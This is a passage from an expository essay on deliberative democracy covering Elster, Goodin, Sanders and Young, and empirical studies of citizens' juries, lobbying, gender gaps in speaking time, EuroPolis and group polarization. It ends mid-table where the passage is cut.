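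These causes should have different effects. Someone who changed her mind because of the comparison with autopsies should waver if a doctor shows her that the cases differ, but someone who changed to relieve discomfort has less reason to care about the doctor's point, and might have changed just as much after repeating a bad argument. Surveying opinions before and after a meeting isn't enough to tell the two causes apart. Researchers would also have to vary the quality of the arguments, the facts people receive and whether they must speak in front of others.

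Even sincere changes of heart can make an outcome worse if only some people have them. Suppose two groups each need six of the building's twelve rooms, but each asks for ten. If the council divides the rooms in proportion to the requests, each group gets six. If a discussion then persuades one group to ask for only the six it needs, that group gets four and a half rooms and the other gets seven and a half. Elster raises this danger against the assumption that some deliberation must be better than none.

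### Self-interest in disguise

Elster raises another objection that applies even when everyone speaks sincerely. There are usually several arrangements that would make everybody better off than if they acted separately, and each gives some group an extra benefit. Because of that benefit, the group may come to prefer that arrangement and then defend it with a theory of how the world works that implies no other arrangement would succeed.

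Suppose the town centre is losing trade. A car park would raise each shopkeeper's income by £4,000 a year and save every other household £100. A bus service would raise each shopkeeper's income by £1,500 and save every other household £250. Both plans help everyone, but a shopkeeper gains £2,500 more from the car park. One shopkeeper reads about towns that revived after building a car park, pays less attention to those that revived after improving their buses, and becomes convinced that only parking can save the centre. At the meeting he sincerely argues that the car park would be best for the whole town.

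Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which a person steers her reasoning towards a conclusion she wants to reach. Elster gives the example of the economic theories behind the early Reagan administration. Since social scientists disagree so much about how societies work, he thinks it is only human to choose a theory that justifies the arrangement one would profit from, and he doesn't accuse the theories' supporters of lying. Elster (2005), in *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation*, quotes a similar remark by Alexis de Tocqueville, who found that political parties act without conviction less often than people suppose, and that they have a talent for forming temporary convictions that suit their interests and feelings at the time.

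Self-interest is harder to detect in a sincere shopkeeper than in a hypocrite. He meets Habermas's sincerity condition, and he would happily accept an equally convenient site for the car park, so offering him one reveals nothing. The other residents can still examine his theory by counting how many shoppers arrive by car, looking at what happened in towns that chose buses, and asking someone who would gain more from a bus service to check his figures. They shouldn't dismiss his theory just because it suits him, since the bus passengers' theory suits them too and one of the two may be right.

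According to *Framing "the Public Interest"* (Ihlen et al., 2018), people new to politics often can't tell their private interest from the public interest, and professional lobbyists teach business clients to make arguments that consider other people's perspectives. A firm can therefore pay for help finding the kind of public reason that a shopkeeper has to work out for himself. This training may improve what the firm proposes, or only how it presents the proposal.

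### What lobbyists say in public and in private

If public exposure makes people less selfish, business lobbyists should talk more about the common good in public than in private. Negotiation theorists instead expect an audience to make negotiators take harder positions and share less information, because the people they represent want to see them fight. *Backstage behaviour?* (Naurin, 2007) tests these competing predictions by studying lobbyists in public and private settings in Sweden and the European Union.

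For the fuller study, the book *Deliberation behind closed doors*, Naurin (2007) interviewed lobbying consultants in Brussels and Stockholm about lobbying scenarios and compared their answers with a sample of previously confidential lobbying letters. The fieldwork included about thirty face-to-face interviews. *Public deliberation — a contradiction in terms?*, also by Naurin, summarizes the results. Industry lobbyists tended to stress their group's selfish interests more in public than in private. Even in the most secretive meetings, successful lobbying involved arguing rather than bargaining.

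The finding about public statements contradicts the simplest version of the civilizing force argument, and Naurin had already suggested why it might fail. A representative addresses several audiences at once. The general public may want to hear about the common good, but the members who pay or elect her want to know that she is on their side. Saying publicly that a policy is good for their industry may help her keep her job, even if it persuades nobody else.

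The finding about private meetings is more encouraging for deliberative democrats, because lobbyists apparently had to give reasons even when nobody outside the room could hear them. This supports Elster's point that argument itself rules out some appeals, and it weakens the claim that people need a public audience to behave well. An official may need a reason she can defend later, which would give a lobbyist an incentive to provide one.

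About thirty interviews with consultants are a small basis for a general rule, and people may misreport how they behave. Naurin doubts how far the results extend to other political actors, and he notes that lobbyists meeting officials aren't making the decision together. A resident at the town meeting usually has no members to impress. The study also compares what people say in different settings, so it can't show whether speaking in public changed what any of them wanted.

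Elster treats an increase in unselfish justifications as a shift from bargaining to arguing, but Naurin points out that arguing also involves trying to convince the other participants. In front of an audience, speakers may pay less attention to one another and use arguments without trying to persuade their opponents, which Naurin thinks is better described as "public relations". A researcher who counts references to the common good in a public debate could mistake public relations for deliberation.

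An audience can also make people reluctant to change their minds. James Madison gave this as the reason the convention that drafted the American constitution in 1787 met behind closed doors. He said later that members who had committed themselves publicly would have felt bound to stay consistent, whereas in private nobody had to keep an opinion that no longer convinced him. The same pressure to stay consistent that stops the shopkeeper from abandoning disabled drivers would also stop an honest member from admitting a mistake.

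Swedish municipalities have been allowed to open their committee meetings to the public since 1994. By 2001, 49 did so routinely, 54 did so occasionally, and 186 kept their meetings closed. Naurin mentions reports that some later closed their meetings again because public discussion had become too stiff. According to Elster, public debate can make people rigid, but closed debate can turn into bargaining over private interests.

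### What a secret ballot lets back in

The town debates in public but votes in secret, so a resident can still vote for a preference she kept quiet about. Whether she does depends on whether the debate changed her mind or only discouraged her from speaking.

| What happened during the debate | What the meeting hears | How she votes in secret |
|---|---|---|
| She hid a selfish or contemptuous aim | Silence, or an impartial argument | By the hidden aim |
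| She moved to a fairer proposal to seem credible | The fairer proposal | For her original proposal, if it is on the ballot |
| She began to think as a citizen | What she wants as a citizen | By whichever ordering the polling booth calls up |
| Reasons or facts changed her mind | Her new view | By her new view |
| She changed her mind to relieve discomfort | Her new view | By her new view |
| She convinced herself that her interest is the town's | A sincere public argument | For her interest, in good faith |

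A secret ballot lets people vote for what they wouldn't ask for in public, but it can't undo a change of mind, whether reasons or discomfort caused it. Hypocrisy can also have a lasting effect on the options, even when it doesn't affect the votes, because a proposal that nobody dared to make never reaches the ballot. If the shopkeeper was too embarrassed to ask for sixty reserved spaces, he has to choose among plans that someone was willing to defend.

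Elster and Goodin give different accounts of the resident who began to think as a citizen. Goodin sees voting as part of the citizen's role, and argues that the tiny chance of affecting the result makes her more likely to vote on principle, even in private. Elster denies that voting must belong to a person's public life, and says the difference between open and secret ballots shows that political acts can be private. If Goodin is right, the resident will vote much as she spoke, but she may not if secrecy leads her to think as a driver again.

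An open vote would put pressure on those who hide their aims. In a secret ballot under plurality voting, the car park beats the shelter 35 to 33. If residents voted by a show of hands, and two of the contemptuous fifteen were too embarrassed to oppose the shelter openly, the shelter would win 35 to 33. But the town's largest employer could also see the hands. If two of the shelter's supporters worked for him and were afraid to vote against his car park, the car park would again win 35 to 33. The totals would match the secret ballot's, but four people would have voted against their preferences.

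A secret ballot protects both the two employees and the two bigots. Elster relies on something like a secret ballot to stop people from voting with the majority against their real wishes. It doesn't help if people have come to share the majority's preference simply because it is the majority's, since they will then vote that way even in secret.

Some groups expect members to give reasons when they vote, as they do in debate. Elster says that good university departments have a norm against voting on an appointment without explaining one's vote. A colleague who dislikes a candidate for personal reasons then needs a better reason to vote no. The norm suits a department where members can safely disagree, but in the town it would require the two employees to explain their votes in front of their employer.

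Unlike ordinary residents, legislators vote on other people's behalf. Elster notes that parliaments in Italy and Colombia have used secret votes. Secrecy makes it harder for members to trade votes, since neither side can check that the other kept its promise. It also prevents constituents from checking whether their representative voted for the policy she defended in public.

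## Deliberation inside one person's head

Goodin thinks a resident alone in the polling booth, with nobody to justify herself to, can still deliberate by weighing the decision in her own mind while imagining how it looks to the people it affects. He calls this internal-reflective deliberation, or "democratic deliberation within". He proposed it in a 2000 essay of that name and developed it in *Reflective Democracy* (Goodin 2003). It requires only some knowledge of other people and a willingness to think about them, whereas self-laundering in public requires a setting that prompts her to think as a citizen.

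### Too many people for one conversation

If each of the town's 100 voters speaks for three minutes, the meeting lasts five hours. In a city of a million voters, a meeting under the same rule would last 50,000 hours, or nearly six years without a break. Deliberative democrats usually try to solve this problem in one of two ways. Goodin rejects both, for reasons Ralston (2010) explains in *Dewey and Goodin on the Value of Monological Deliberation*.

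One solution is to let fewer people talk. In the political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative polls, a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire before and after discussing an issue. The change in their answers is meant to show how the whole population's opinions would change if everyone could do the same. Goodin objects that the sample's opinions might not change in the way the whole population's would. The other solution is to let everyone talk but limit how much of what they say reaches the people who decide, as in Habermas's two-level model. Goodin complains that this gives everyone "a voice but no one a hearing".

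Goodin's alternative starts from ordinary conversation. Even when two people talk face to face, the listener has to work out for herself what the speaker means and whether it should change her mind. He suggests she can do something similar with people she has only heard or read about, by imagining herself in their position and asking what they would say about a proposal.

Goodin also sees an advantage in thinking alone, because a person can compare several viewpoints at once, while only one person can speak at a time in a meeting. Drawing on Herbert Simon's research on attention, he puts the number at five extra perspectives, according to Ralston. That is very few in a city of a million, so the result depends heavily on which five the person chooses. A motorist who imagines only other motorists may end up even surer that the town needs parking.

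### How imagining others could change a preference

Suppose a resident plans to vote for the car park because she is tired of driving round looking for a space. Before she votes, she imagines what the man who slept on the building's steps would say. He might ask why saving her ten minutes matters more than giving him a bed. If she can't find an answer that satisfies her, she may rank the shelter first. Her preference would then have been transformed, so the clerk would have nothing to exclude. Embarrassment is less likely to have caused the change than at a public meeting, because nobody was watching.

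Goodin expects citizens to be responsive and responsible. As Ralston explains, responsive citizens take account of the evidence and experience behind other people's beliefs, and responsible citizens consider how their choices affect everyone, including people who live elsewhere or in the future. But nothing makes residents go through this exercise, so the fifteen contemptuous ones can refuse. Klosko (2005), in *Democracy and Liberty*, notes that Goodin admits he is relying on "unenforceable appeals to 'good will'".

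Even a willing resident can't imagine people she knows nothing about. Goodin therefore wants governments to widen access to education, art, literature and a greater range of views. He quotes the philosopher John Dewey, who called artists "the real purveyors of news". A resident may know how many people sleep rough in her town, but a novel about one of them could show her what it is like to search for a toilet at four in the morning. News reports and getting to know people unlike herself can help too. But any of these can mislead her. If the local paper mentions homeless people only when the police arrest one, she will probably imagine someone dangerous.

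### People who cannot come to the meeting

People reflecting on their own can consider the interests of those who cannot join a discussion. Klosko reports that Goodin wants citizens to consider "mute" interests, such as those of future generations and the natural environment. A Lancaster University page quotes a 1996 essay in which Goodin describes democracy as a process in which people "come to internalize the interests of each other" and of the larger world. Goodin thinks nature's interests may deserve a vote of their own but that giving them one is impractical, so people have to represent those interests in their own thinking.

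Whether people imagine the future depends partly on the occasion. In *Deepening Democracy for the Long Term*, Smith (2023) contrasts everyday decisions, in which people rarely take a long-term view, with events designed to make participants think about the future. *The Deliberative Democratic Inclusion of Future Generations* recommends minipublics, small bodies of citizens usually chosen by lot to deliberate on an issue, partly to improve how the public imagines future people.

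Residents can still disagree about what future people would say. One may imagine great-grandchildren who are grateful for a library, while another imagines them grateful that the town stayed out of debt. Nobody can ask the great-grandchildren which is right, but the only alternative to imagining their views is to leave them out of the deliberation.

### The Bloomfield Track jury

Goodin and the political scientist Simon Niemeyer looked for evidence of internal reflection in a dispute over the Bloomfield Track, a road through the rainforest of Far North Queensland, Australia, that only four-wheel-drive vehicles could use. Its extension in the early 1980s led to protests and arrests, and the surrounding area later became a World Heritage site. People worried that mud from the road was damaging the coral reef offshore, but isolated communities at its northern end wanted access.

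In January 2000, twelve people spent four days considering the road's future as a citizens' jury, a small group that hears witnesses and then discusses what to recommend. According to the timetable on Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects, the jurors were briefed and then visited the road on the first day. Over the next two days they heard witnesses on costs, tourism, the rainforest and the reef, as well as members of local and Indigenous communities. On the last day they discussed the evidence and wrote a report.

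Researchers surveyed the jurors at the start, after they heard the witnesses, and at the end. They used Q methodology, which looks for shared patterns in how people respond to a whole set of statements. The jurors rated 42 statements about the road on a nine-point scale of agreement. They also ranked five options: sealing the road with bitumen, covering it in gravel, stabilizing its steep slopes, leaving it alone, and closing it (Niemeyer and Dryzek, 2007, *The Ends of Deliberation*). According to Participedia, closure rose from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

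In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) report that the jurors' attitudes changed much more while they were receiving information than during the formal discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer attribute much of the earlier change to "deliberation within". They also think the jurors took in the information differently because they knew they would soon have to defend a position to one another.

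The information phase came first and lasted three times as long as the discussion, so three-quarters of the change would have fallen within it if opinions had moved at a steady rate. In *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021) recount the reply that the changes were neither continuous, nor all in one direction, nor proportional to the length of each phase. This is a good answer to the suggestion of steady drift, but it leaves other explanations open. The jurors questioned witnesses and chatted among themselves during the information phase, so they weren't only reflecting privately. The witnesses' authority was the second most important reason for the changes, and a juror who defers to an engineer may not have imagined anyone else's point of view.

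New facts could also have changed the rankings by themselves. Niemeyer and Dryzek describe one group, the "Propitiatists", who cared most about the environment but wanted to upgrade the road because they thought this would reduce the mud. If a witness had persuaded one of them that gravel wouldn't help, she might have switched to supporting closure without caring any more or less about other people. A survey can't show whether she switched because she had imagined living at the end of the road or only because she had learned that gravel wouldn't help. The study also covered only one road and one jury of twelve people, so the result might have been different elsewhere.

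### Later tests of when people change their minds

Thompson and colleagues studied three citizens' juries about wind farms in Scotland in 2013 and 2014, with 47 jurors in all. This time the jurors received information on one day and held their discussion on another, with a break of two or three weeks in between. They answered questionnaires at the start, after hearing the witnesses, after the break and after the discussion. The table shows their average support for wind power on a scale from −12 to 12.

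| When the jurors answered | Average support | Change since the last questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.64 | |
| After the witnesses | −0.47 | −3.11 |
| After the break | −0.49 | −0.02 |
| After the discussion | −1.30 | −0.81 |

Nearly four-fifths of the drop came on the information day, although the discussion day was at least as long. One town, Helensburgh, accounted for much of it, and a regression combining the three juries gave only marginal evidence of the drop. Still, the pattern matches the one in Queensland. Thompson and colleagues also cite Canadian citizens' assemblies that held discussions both before and after the information session, and there the information session again influenced attitudes the most. So the effect doesn't seem to arise just because information usually comes first.

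The break is harder for Goodin's account to explain. The jurors had at least two weeks to think at home, and 88 percent looked for more information, yet their average position hardly moved. Some may have become more favourable and others less so, which an average would hide. They may also have done their reflecting while listening to the witnesses. But if private reflection alone often changed people's minds, one would expect more change during the break.

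In Ireland in 2011, researchers gave a control group the same information packs as the members of a minipublic, but the control group didn't meet to discuss them. Thompson and colleagues report that the control group's members changed their opinions less. Either the discussion itself made the difference, or the minipublic's members read more carefully because they expected to discuss the packs. Researchers could separate these explanations by adding a third group that prepares for a discussion and then learns it won't take place.

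If people reflect seriously because they expect to face one another, the internal reflection Goodin proposes depends on real conversation, even when the reflection comes first. Most voters in a large country don't expect to explain their vote to anyone, so they would lack the incentive to reflect that the jurors had.

### An imagined person cannot object

The main objection to internal reflection is that the people someone imagines can't tell her she has got them wrong. Suppose a homeowner pictures the homeless man on the steps, decides that he wants a warm bed, and votes for a shelter that doesn't admit animals. The man has a dog and would rather sleep outside than give it up. He could tell her so at a meeting, but in her imagination he is grateful for the shelter. Habermas rejected Kant's solitary test for much the same reason.

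Even people with a strong motive to understand others often misjudge them. An official's career can depend on knowing what constituents want, whereas an ordinary voter loses nothing if she is wrong about a stranger. Yet *Democracy without Shortcuts* (Lafont 2020) cites research by the political scientists David Broockman and Christopher Skovron showing a wide gap between what officials think their constituents want on prominent issues and what those constituents actually want.

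*Perspective Mistaking* (2018), by the psychologists Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley, tests the point more directly. It reports 25 experiments on whether telling people to take someone else's perspective helps them judge what that person thinks or feels. In some, participants had to predict their spouse's preferences or tell whether someone was lying. Taking the other person's perspective made participants less self-centred, but it didn't consistently make them more accurate, and it sometimes made them more confident. In the final experiment, talking to the other person did make participants more accurate. These weren't political judgements, but the homeowner made the same kind of mistake when she replaced her own wishes with a wrong guess about his.

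A stereotype makes the problem worse. If one of the fifteen imagines a homeless man who would wreck the building, he has another reason to vote against the shelter. Better information might correct the picture, but only if he is willing to believe it. Conversation may also help. The political scientist Lala Muradova argues in *Seeing the Other Side?* (2021) that people are more likely to take others' perspectives when a discussion includes diverse viewpoints and combines factual arguments with personal stories.

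### Reflection and conversation compared

Klosko complains that Goodin removes the most distinctive element of deliberative democracy, which is people deliberating with one another. He thinks Goodin makes a strong case that deliberative democracy could do without it, since real discussion of a bitter disagreement is as likely to cause conflict as agreement. But he regards this as a *reductio ad absurdum* of the whole enterprise, because if private reflection captures what matters in deliberation, deliberative democracy amounts to little more than telling citizens to think before they vote.

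Ralston shows that Goodin wants internal reflection to complement discussion, for example by helping a small assembly consider people who can't attend. Yet Goodin also describes suitable internal reflection as "broadly on par with" discussion, and says that the better people reflect, the less it matters that mass societies can't deliberate together. Those remarks make reflection sound more like a substitute for discussion. Reflection is easier to defend as a supplement, because it and discussion correct different faults in a preference.

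| What is wrong with the preference | Reflecting alone | Talking with others |
|---|---|---|
| She forgot that the decision affects other people | Can correct it, if she thinks of them | Can correct it, if they or their allies are present |
| She is mistaken about what someone needs | Corrects it only if she finds better information | The person can tell her |
| She relies on a stereotype | May reinforce it | The person can challenge it, if she listens |
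| She ignores people who aren't born yet | Can correct it, but nobody can check her picture of them | Others can question her picture, but they are guessing too |
| She adopted the majority's view to fit in | Gives her a chance to reconsider in private | May add to the pressure |

Contempt held on principle can survive both methods, as it survives self-laundering. For the other faults, it may matter whether people reflect or talk first. The council could ask residents to write down what they think the man on the steps would say about the shelter, and then invite him to speak. The homeowner would discover her mistake about the dog and have reason to be less sure of her guesses about people she can't ask.

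## Who gets heard in deliberation

People in a deliberation can correct each other's mistakes only if they listen to each other. Deliberative theorists usually give everyone an equal right to speak, but that right doesn't oblige anyone to listen. In *Against Deliberation*, Lynn Sanders (1997) argues that people with the same rights in a discussion still differ in their chance of being heard, and that people who are already disadvantaged have the worst chance. If she is right, deliberation sometimes filters out a defensible demand because of who makes it.

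### Equal rights and unequal attention

In deliberation, some kinds of people regularly speak more than others, and members of dominant groups may take everyone else less seriously without noticing. Sanders admits that opposing deliberation "seems irrational", since deliberation promises to settle conflicts with reasons, but she also remarks that "one cannot counter a pernicious group dynamic with a good reason" (quoted in Gerber 2014, *Equal Partners in Dialogue*). A better argument won't necessarily help a speaker whom others discount, because they may discount the argument too.

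How people speak also affects whether they are heard. As Scudder (2015) explains, Sanders and the political philosopher Iris Marion Young both hold that allowing only rational argument favours people who already have power, including white men, because it excludes those who speak emotionally or use rhetoric. Calm, general argument is a skill people often learn at university or in professional jobs. A retired solicitor knows how to say that a policy "has a disproportionate effect", while a man who has never sat through a meeting may shout. This objection would apply even if everyone agreed on which reasons were reasonable.

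Other people never attend the meeting. Elster considers requiring citizens to take part in political discussion to earn the right to vote. One argument is that this would select people who care enough to give up their time, but he points out that charging for the vote would do so just as well. A better argument is that discussion would make people better qualified to vote. Elster replies that those who clear a high threshold for participation come disproportionately from the privileged part of the population. The town's five-hour meeting, for example, suits the solicitor better than a cleaner who starts work at six. At worst, those who take part would be a self-elected elite who spend time on politics because they want power. He concludes that institutions must balance demanding discussion against less demanding forms of participation.

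Disadvantaged people may still want to deliberate. Gerber cites research by Michael Neblo and his colleagues, who found that groups normally reluctant to take part in conventional politics were more willing to deliberate. She suggests they may hope for a better hearing there. But parents who want to take part still need childcare.

### Young's additions to argument

Young wants discussions to include greeting, rhetoric and narrative alongside argument. She writes that these forms "supplement argument by providing ways of speaking across difference" (reproduced in Internet: Knowledge and Community's *Elements of communicative democracy*).

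Greeting means acknowledging the other participants as people worth addressing. A chair who thanks the shopkeepers by name and then calls on "the gentleman at the back" acknowledges the shopkeepers more fully than the man. Rhetoric includes emotional and figurative language, and the ways a speaker adapts what he says to his audience and the occasion.

According to Internet: Knowledge and Community's *Storytelling*, narrative can show others what life is like for people in a particular social position, explain where their values come from, and describe the whole society as it looks from there. The man on the steps knows which public toilets close at six and which doorways the police clear first, and perhaps nobody on the council does.

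In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, Young also questions the demand that citizens set aside their local loyalties and affiliations to look for a common good. This demand seems to leave citizens only two choices, forming selfish interest groups or ignoring their differences. She thinks people can instead use their different positions to inform one another.

Rhetoric and storytelling are skills too. A developer can hire someone to write a moving speech about his grandfather's shop, and one vivid story about a fire at a shelter may outweigh years of safe operation elsewhere. Wu (2022), in *論審議的多元溝通模式*, therefore defends rhetoric and narrative only where they meet minimum standards, and claims they can reduce exclusion to some extent.

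### One grievance in two voices

Suppose a council contractor hoses down the steps of an empty building at five every morning, and one February he soaks two men asleep there. At the town meeting, one of them says, "You hosed us like dogs. Terry was in hospital a week, and you sit here going on about parking." A solicitor makes the same complaint differently: "The cleaning schedule exposes people to cold water in freezing weather. The risk of hypothermia is foreseeable, and washing the steps at noon would avoid it at no extra cost."

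A solicitor and another man both complain that the council endangered people for no good reason. The solicitor is easy to agree with because he identifies the risk and offers a remedy. The other man accuses his listeners of not caring and leaves them to work out the principle for themselves, but only he mentions that somebody ended up in hospital. If the solicitor is absent and the chair rules the other man out of order, the council may drop a complaint that it couldn't have answered.

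Participants may accept a poor claim because someone puts it well. A consultant might tell a meeting that "rough sleeping is strongly associated with reduced footfall, and a prudent authority would give that due weight". He sounds balanced, but he gives no source and doesn't consider that people may sleep in shop doorways because the shops have already closed down.

Unequal attention can remove a sound claim in the same ways that deliberation is supposed to remove contempt. The council may exclude the man's complaint by ignoring it. He may censor himself at the next meeting because people rolled their eyes at this one. Or he may stop wanting the council to act because he decides the complaint was never worth making, much as Elster's fox decides the grapes are sour. Someone who saw only the final ballots might think that deliberation had worked as intended.

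### An experiment on who speaks

A participant may get little time to speak, give arguments that others consider poor, or have no effect on what the group thinks. These problems need separate measurements because speaking time is not a reliable measure of how much someone persuades others.

Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, measured speaking time in 94 groups of five people at two sites in the United States. They randomly varied the number of women in each group and whether the group decided by majority or unanimously. Each group had to choose the most just way to redistribute income, knowing that its choice would apply to money the members were about to earn. The groups talked for about 25 minutes on average and then voted by secret ballot. An equal share of the discussion would have been 20 percent per person. The table shows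 the results for the mixed groups.

| Women in the group | Majority rule: average man | Majority rule: average woman | Unanimity: average man | Unanimity: average woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% | 13.0% | 20.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 25.5% | 16.3% | 24.0% | 17.3% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

Under majority rule, a lone woman spoke about 60 percent as much as the average man in her group, and women spoke as much as men only when there were four women in the group. Under unanimity, the gaps in groups with one or two women were small enough that they could be due to chance, but a lone man took up 29 percent of the discussion. Karpowitz and colleagues suggest that when a group needs everyone's consent, people in a minority believe that their contribution matters. Women in the minority then speak an equal share, while men in the minority speak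 more than that. Women also talked longer in all-female groups than in mixed groups where they were the majority, which is relevant to the case for letting disadvantaged people first talk among themselves.

Neither a person's egalitarian attitudes nor whether she agreed with most of her group beforehand explained why the women spoke less. The researchers took account of attitudes in case the women held different views about redistribution, and of agreement in case somebody else had already said what they thought.

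After the discussion, each participant privately named the most influential member of the group. When women were the minority, a woman was named most often in 13 percent of groups under majority rule and 25 percent under unanimity. When women were the majority, the figures were 73 and 53 percent. Each percentage comes from 15 to 17 groups, so the difference between 13 and 25 percent is two groups. However, in a regression covering all the mixed groups, the number of women and the decision rule together affected the influence gap.

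Karpowitz and colleagues estimate that speaking time accounts for 59 percent of this combined effect. That estimate is less secure than their findings about speaking time itself, because they didn't randomly assign speaking time. Talking a lot may make a person seem influential, but she may also talk a lot because the others already defer to her. They also studied perceived influence, not whose preferences won.

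Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, examined how participants interrupted one another. When women were few and the group used majority rule, they faced a high ratio of hostile to supportive interruptions, and both they and others then saw them as less influential. Under unanimity, or when there were more women, the balance became positive. Men showed no such pattern. The article also quotes a doctor who served on charity committees and felt that nobody heard or agreed with her comments: "And then I clam up." Her silence was not evidence against her views, because nobody had refuted them.

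### Time, quality and influence in EuroPolis

Those American groups had no moderator. Deliberative polls give participants balanced information and trained facilitators, so they offer a fairer test of what organized deliberation can do. EuroPolis, held in Brussels in May 2009, brought together about 350 citizens from all 27 countries then in the European Union.

Gerber studied thirteen of its 25 small groups as they discussed immigration for about an hour and a half. One participant spoke for more than 26 minutes, while eleven people never spoke. Other things being equal, women spoke for about half as long as men. Participants from the newer member states of central and eastern Europe spoke for less than half as long as western Europeans, though that difference could have been due to chance. Working-class participants didn't speak for significantly less time, but they seem to have spoken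 less often.

Gerber also counted how many other members referred to each speaker's views in a neutral or respectful way. Working-class speakers received 39 percent less of this attention. Women who spoke received about as much as men, except in the groups with the widest mix of nationalities. People who spoke more often generally received more attention, with a correlation of 0.73. In most groups, women and working-class participants themselves referred to members of the dominant group more than to one another.

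Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues (2016), in *Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll (EuroPolis)*, assessed the quality of the 944 speeches in those groups by how fully speakers justified their claims and whether they considered the common good, respected others, and asked questions. They judged each participant by his or her best showing on each standard, so that no one had to perform perfectly every time. Some people met all the standards, but working-class participants were less likely to deliberate to a high standard.

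Sanders's objection applies to the scoring as well as to the meeting. The coders classed a justification as "inferior" if a speaker supported a conclusion only with illustrations. The story of the man whom the contractor overcharged would count as inferior, although it may be the most important fact anyone mentions. The researchers recorded storytelling separately, but a good story didn't raise the rating of an inferior justification. The class difference may therefore partly reflect how people speak rather than how well they reason.

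Participants changed their opinions more often when the discussion included rational justification, which suggests that reasons can change preferences. This is also a concern, because working-class participants were less likely to offer such justification. That doesn't prove that advantaged participants got their way, since some of them may have argued for policies that helped others. Gerber and colleagues say that researchers would have to compare many such events to find out whether advantaged participants regularly impose their original views.

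Results from other events are mixed. Gerber reports that researchers found inequalities by gender, education and age in a Danish deliberative poll about the single European currency in 2000, and similar ones in a Finnish discussion of nuclear power. Online polls about the 2004 American presidential nominations and, in 2005, about health care and education showed none. Greater anonymity online may have made people less likely to defer to one another, but the topics and participants also differed.

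### What could make the hearing fairer

Supporters of deliberative polls expect facilitators to keep the discussion balanced. EuroPolis had trained facilitators, but large gaps remained, so their presence isn't enough. The gaps might have been larger without them, but the study had no unfacilitated groups for comparison. Karpowitz and colleagues observe that moderators tend to focus more on airing different views than on giving disadvantaged people equal time. A facilitator might do better by calling on the silent members first. She could also restate the man's complaint in calmer words, much as AI mediators restate written opinions, if he could check that she had kept his point.

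The evidence for unanimity is stronger, because the researchers assigned the decision rule at random. The results support unanimity when women are few and majority rule when they are a large majority. The experiment included only white, non-Hispanic participants in groups of five, so we can't conclude from it that unanimity would help working-class speakers or ethnic minorities. Karpowitz and colleagues also acknowledge that unanimity may pressure minorities to go along with the group. And it gives everyone a veto, so any one of the town's fifteen contemptuous residents could block the shelter permanently. Unanimity would be a better rule for a small committee preparing the options than for the town's final decision.

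Sanders recommends testimony, in which people describe their situation in their own words without first having to find common ground with their audience. Deliberative democrats can accept this as a kind of reason-giving. When the man says that Terry went to hospital, he gives the council a reason to change the cleaning schedule, even if he doesn't state a principle.

Krause, in *How Deliberation Feels*, goes further and argues that nobody can decide what to do by reason alone. She cites studies of patients with damage to parts of the brain associated with feeling, who could often analyse costs and benefits but couldn't decide what to do. Cohen holds that a reason is a consideration other people have reason to accept, and Krause thinks that in practice they accept it because it connects with something they already care about. The man's anger might remind the other residents that they too would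 hate to wake up soaked in February. Krause still wants deliberation to be impartial and would exclude some feelings, so contempt wouldn't be admissible just because it was sincere.

This is a good argument for letting people testify, but neither the American experiment nor EuroPolis tested whether testimony makes discussion more equal. Researchers could test this by encouraging personal stories in some groups but not others, then comparing how often working-class participants spoke and whether anyone took up their claims.

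Cohen defends the ideal of deliberation against critics like Sanders. In an essay excerpted by Crooked Timber, he says that unequal power is "a concern about its application" and not a criticism of the ideal. He accepts that people sometimes need threats and open conflict to make the powerful listen, but says this no more reduces deliberation to bargaining than needing an espresso to concentrate on a mathematical proof reduces the proof to a caffeine high.

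The experiment supports Cohen up to a point, since the gender gap disappeared under some conditions and so isn't inevitable in discussion. But a council filters preferences through the meeting it actually holds. If it drops the man's complaint after an unequal discussion, it can't justify that by saying an ideal discussion would have treated him fairly.

### Compared with voting and lobbying

Voting protects quiet people better than discussion does. A lone woman in a group deciding by majority rule had 13 percent of the talking time but 20 percent of the votes. Gerber and colleagues note that deliberation also demands more of people than voting does, which is why critics expect education and other resources to matter more in deliberation. However, voters can't use a ballot to explain that a contractor soaked two men, and they can choose only among the options they are given. Someone who isn't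 on the electoral roll can't even do that. What he says at the meeting, or what an ally says for him, may be his only influence on the decision.

Lobbying gives him even less chance of being heard. A firm can pay for as many meetings as officials will grant, but nobody has to give him a turn or check whether he has spoken. A deliberative poll at least chooses its participants at random and invites them all to speak, even if they don't speak equally. These are differences in design, and comparing only speaking times couldn't show which system produces fairer decisions.

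A town that both deliberates and votes may combine the strengths of each, but it may also carry inequality in the discussion into the vote. If the meeting has convinced a resident that her sound complaint is foolish, her vote will reflect that belief, even though all votes count equally.

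## Group polarization and discussion among the like-minded

People who get a poor hearing at a mixed meeting might do better to talk among themselves first. Theorists call this enclave deliberation, meaning discussion among people who already share an outlook or a social position. It carries a well-documented risk that psychologists call group polarization, in which members tend to move further in the direction they already leaned. In *The Law of Group Polarization*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1999) complained that legal and political theorists had almost entirely neglected this finding. He asked why anyone should celebrate discussion if it mostly strengthens the opinions people bring to it.

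### How discussion pushes people outwards

Research on group polarization began in 1961 with James Stoner's experiment on risk. Male graduate students of industrial management considered questions such as whether someone with a secure job should join a new company, and gave the minimum chance of the company being financially sound that would justify the move. They answered alone, agreed on an answer as a group, and then answered privately again. Twelve of the thirteen groups accepted more risk than their median member had at first. In the final private answers, 39 percent of the students accepted more risk than they had at first, 16 percent accepted less, and 45 percent hadn't changed.

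Later groups sometimes became more cautious, for example about whether to marry or whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. The direction depended on which way the members already leaned, and those who leaned furthest moved furthest. In this research, "extreme" means only further along the researchers' scale, so an extreme answer may still be right.

Sunstein describes two main causes. One is a skewed pool of arguments. Suppose there are six good arguments for the town's car park and six equally good ones against it. A resident's position is the number of arguments she knows for the car park minus the number she knows against it, so someone who knew all twelve would be at zero. Three residents who favour the car park meet to discuss it.

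| Resident | Arguments for | Arguments against | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
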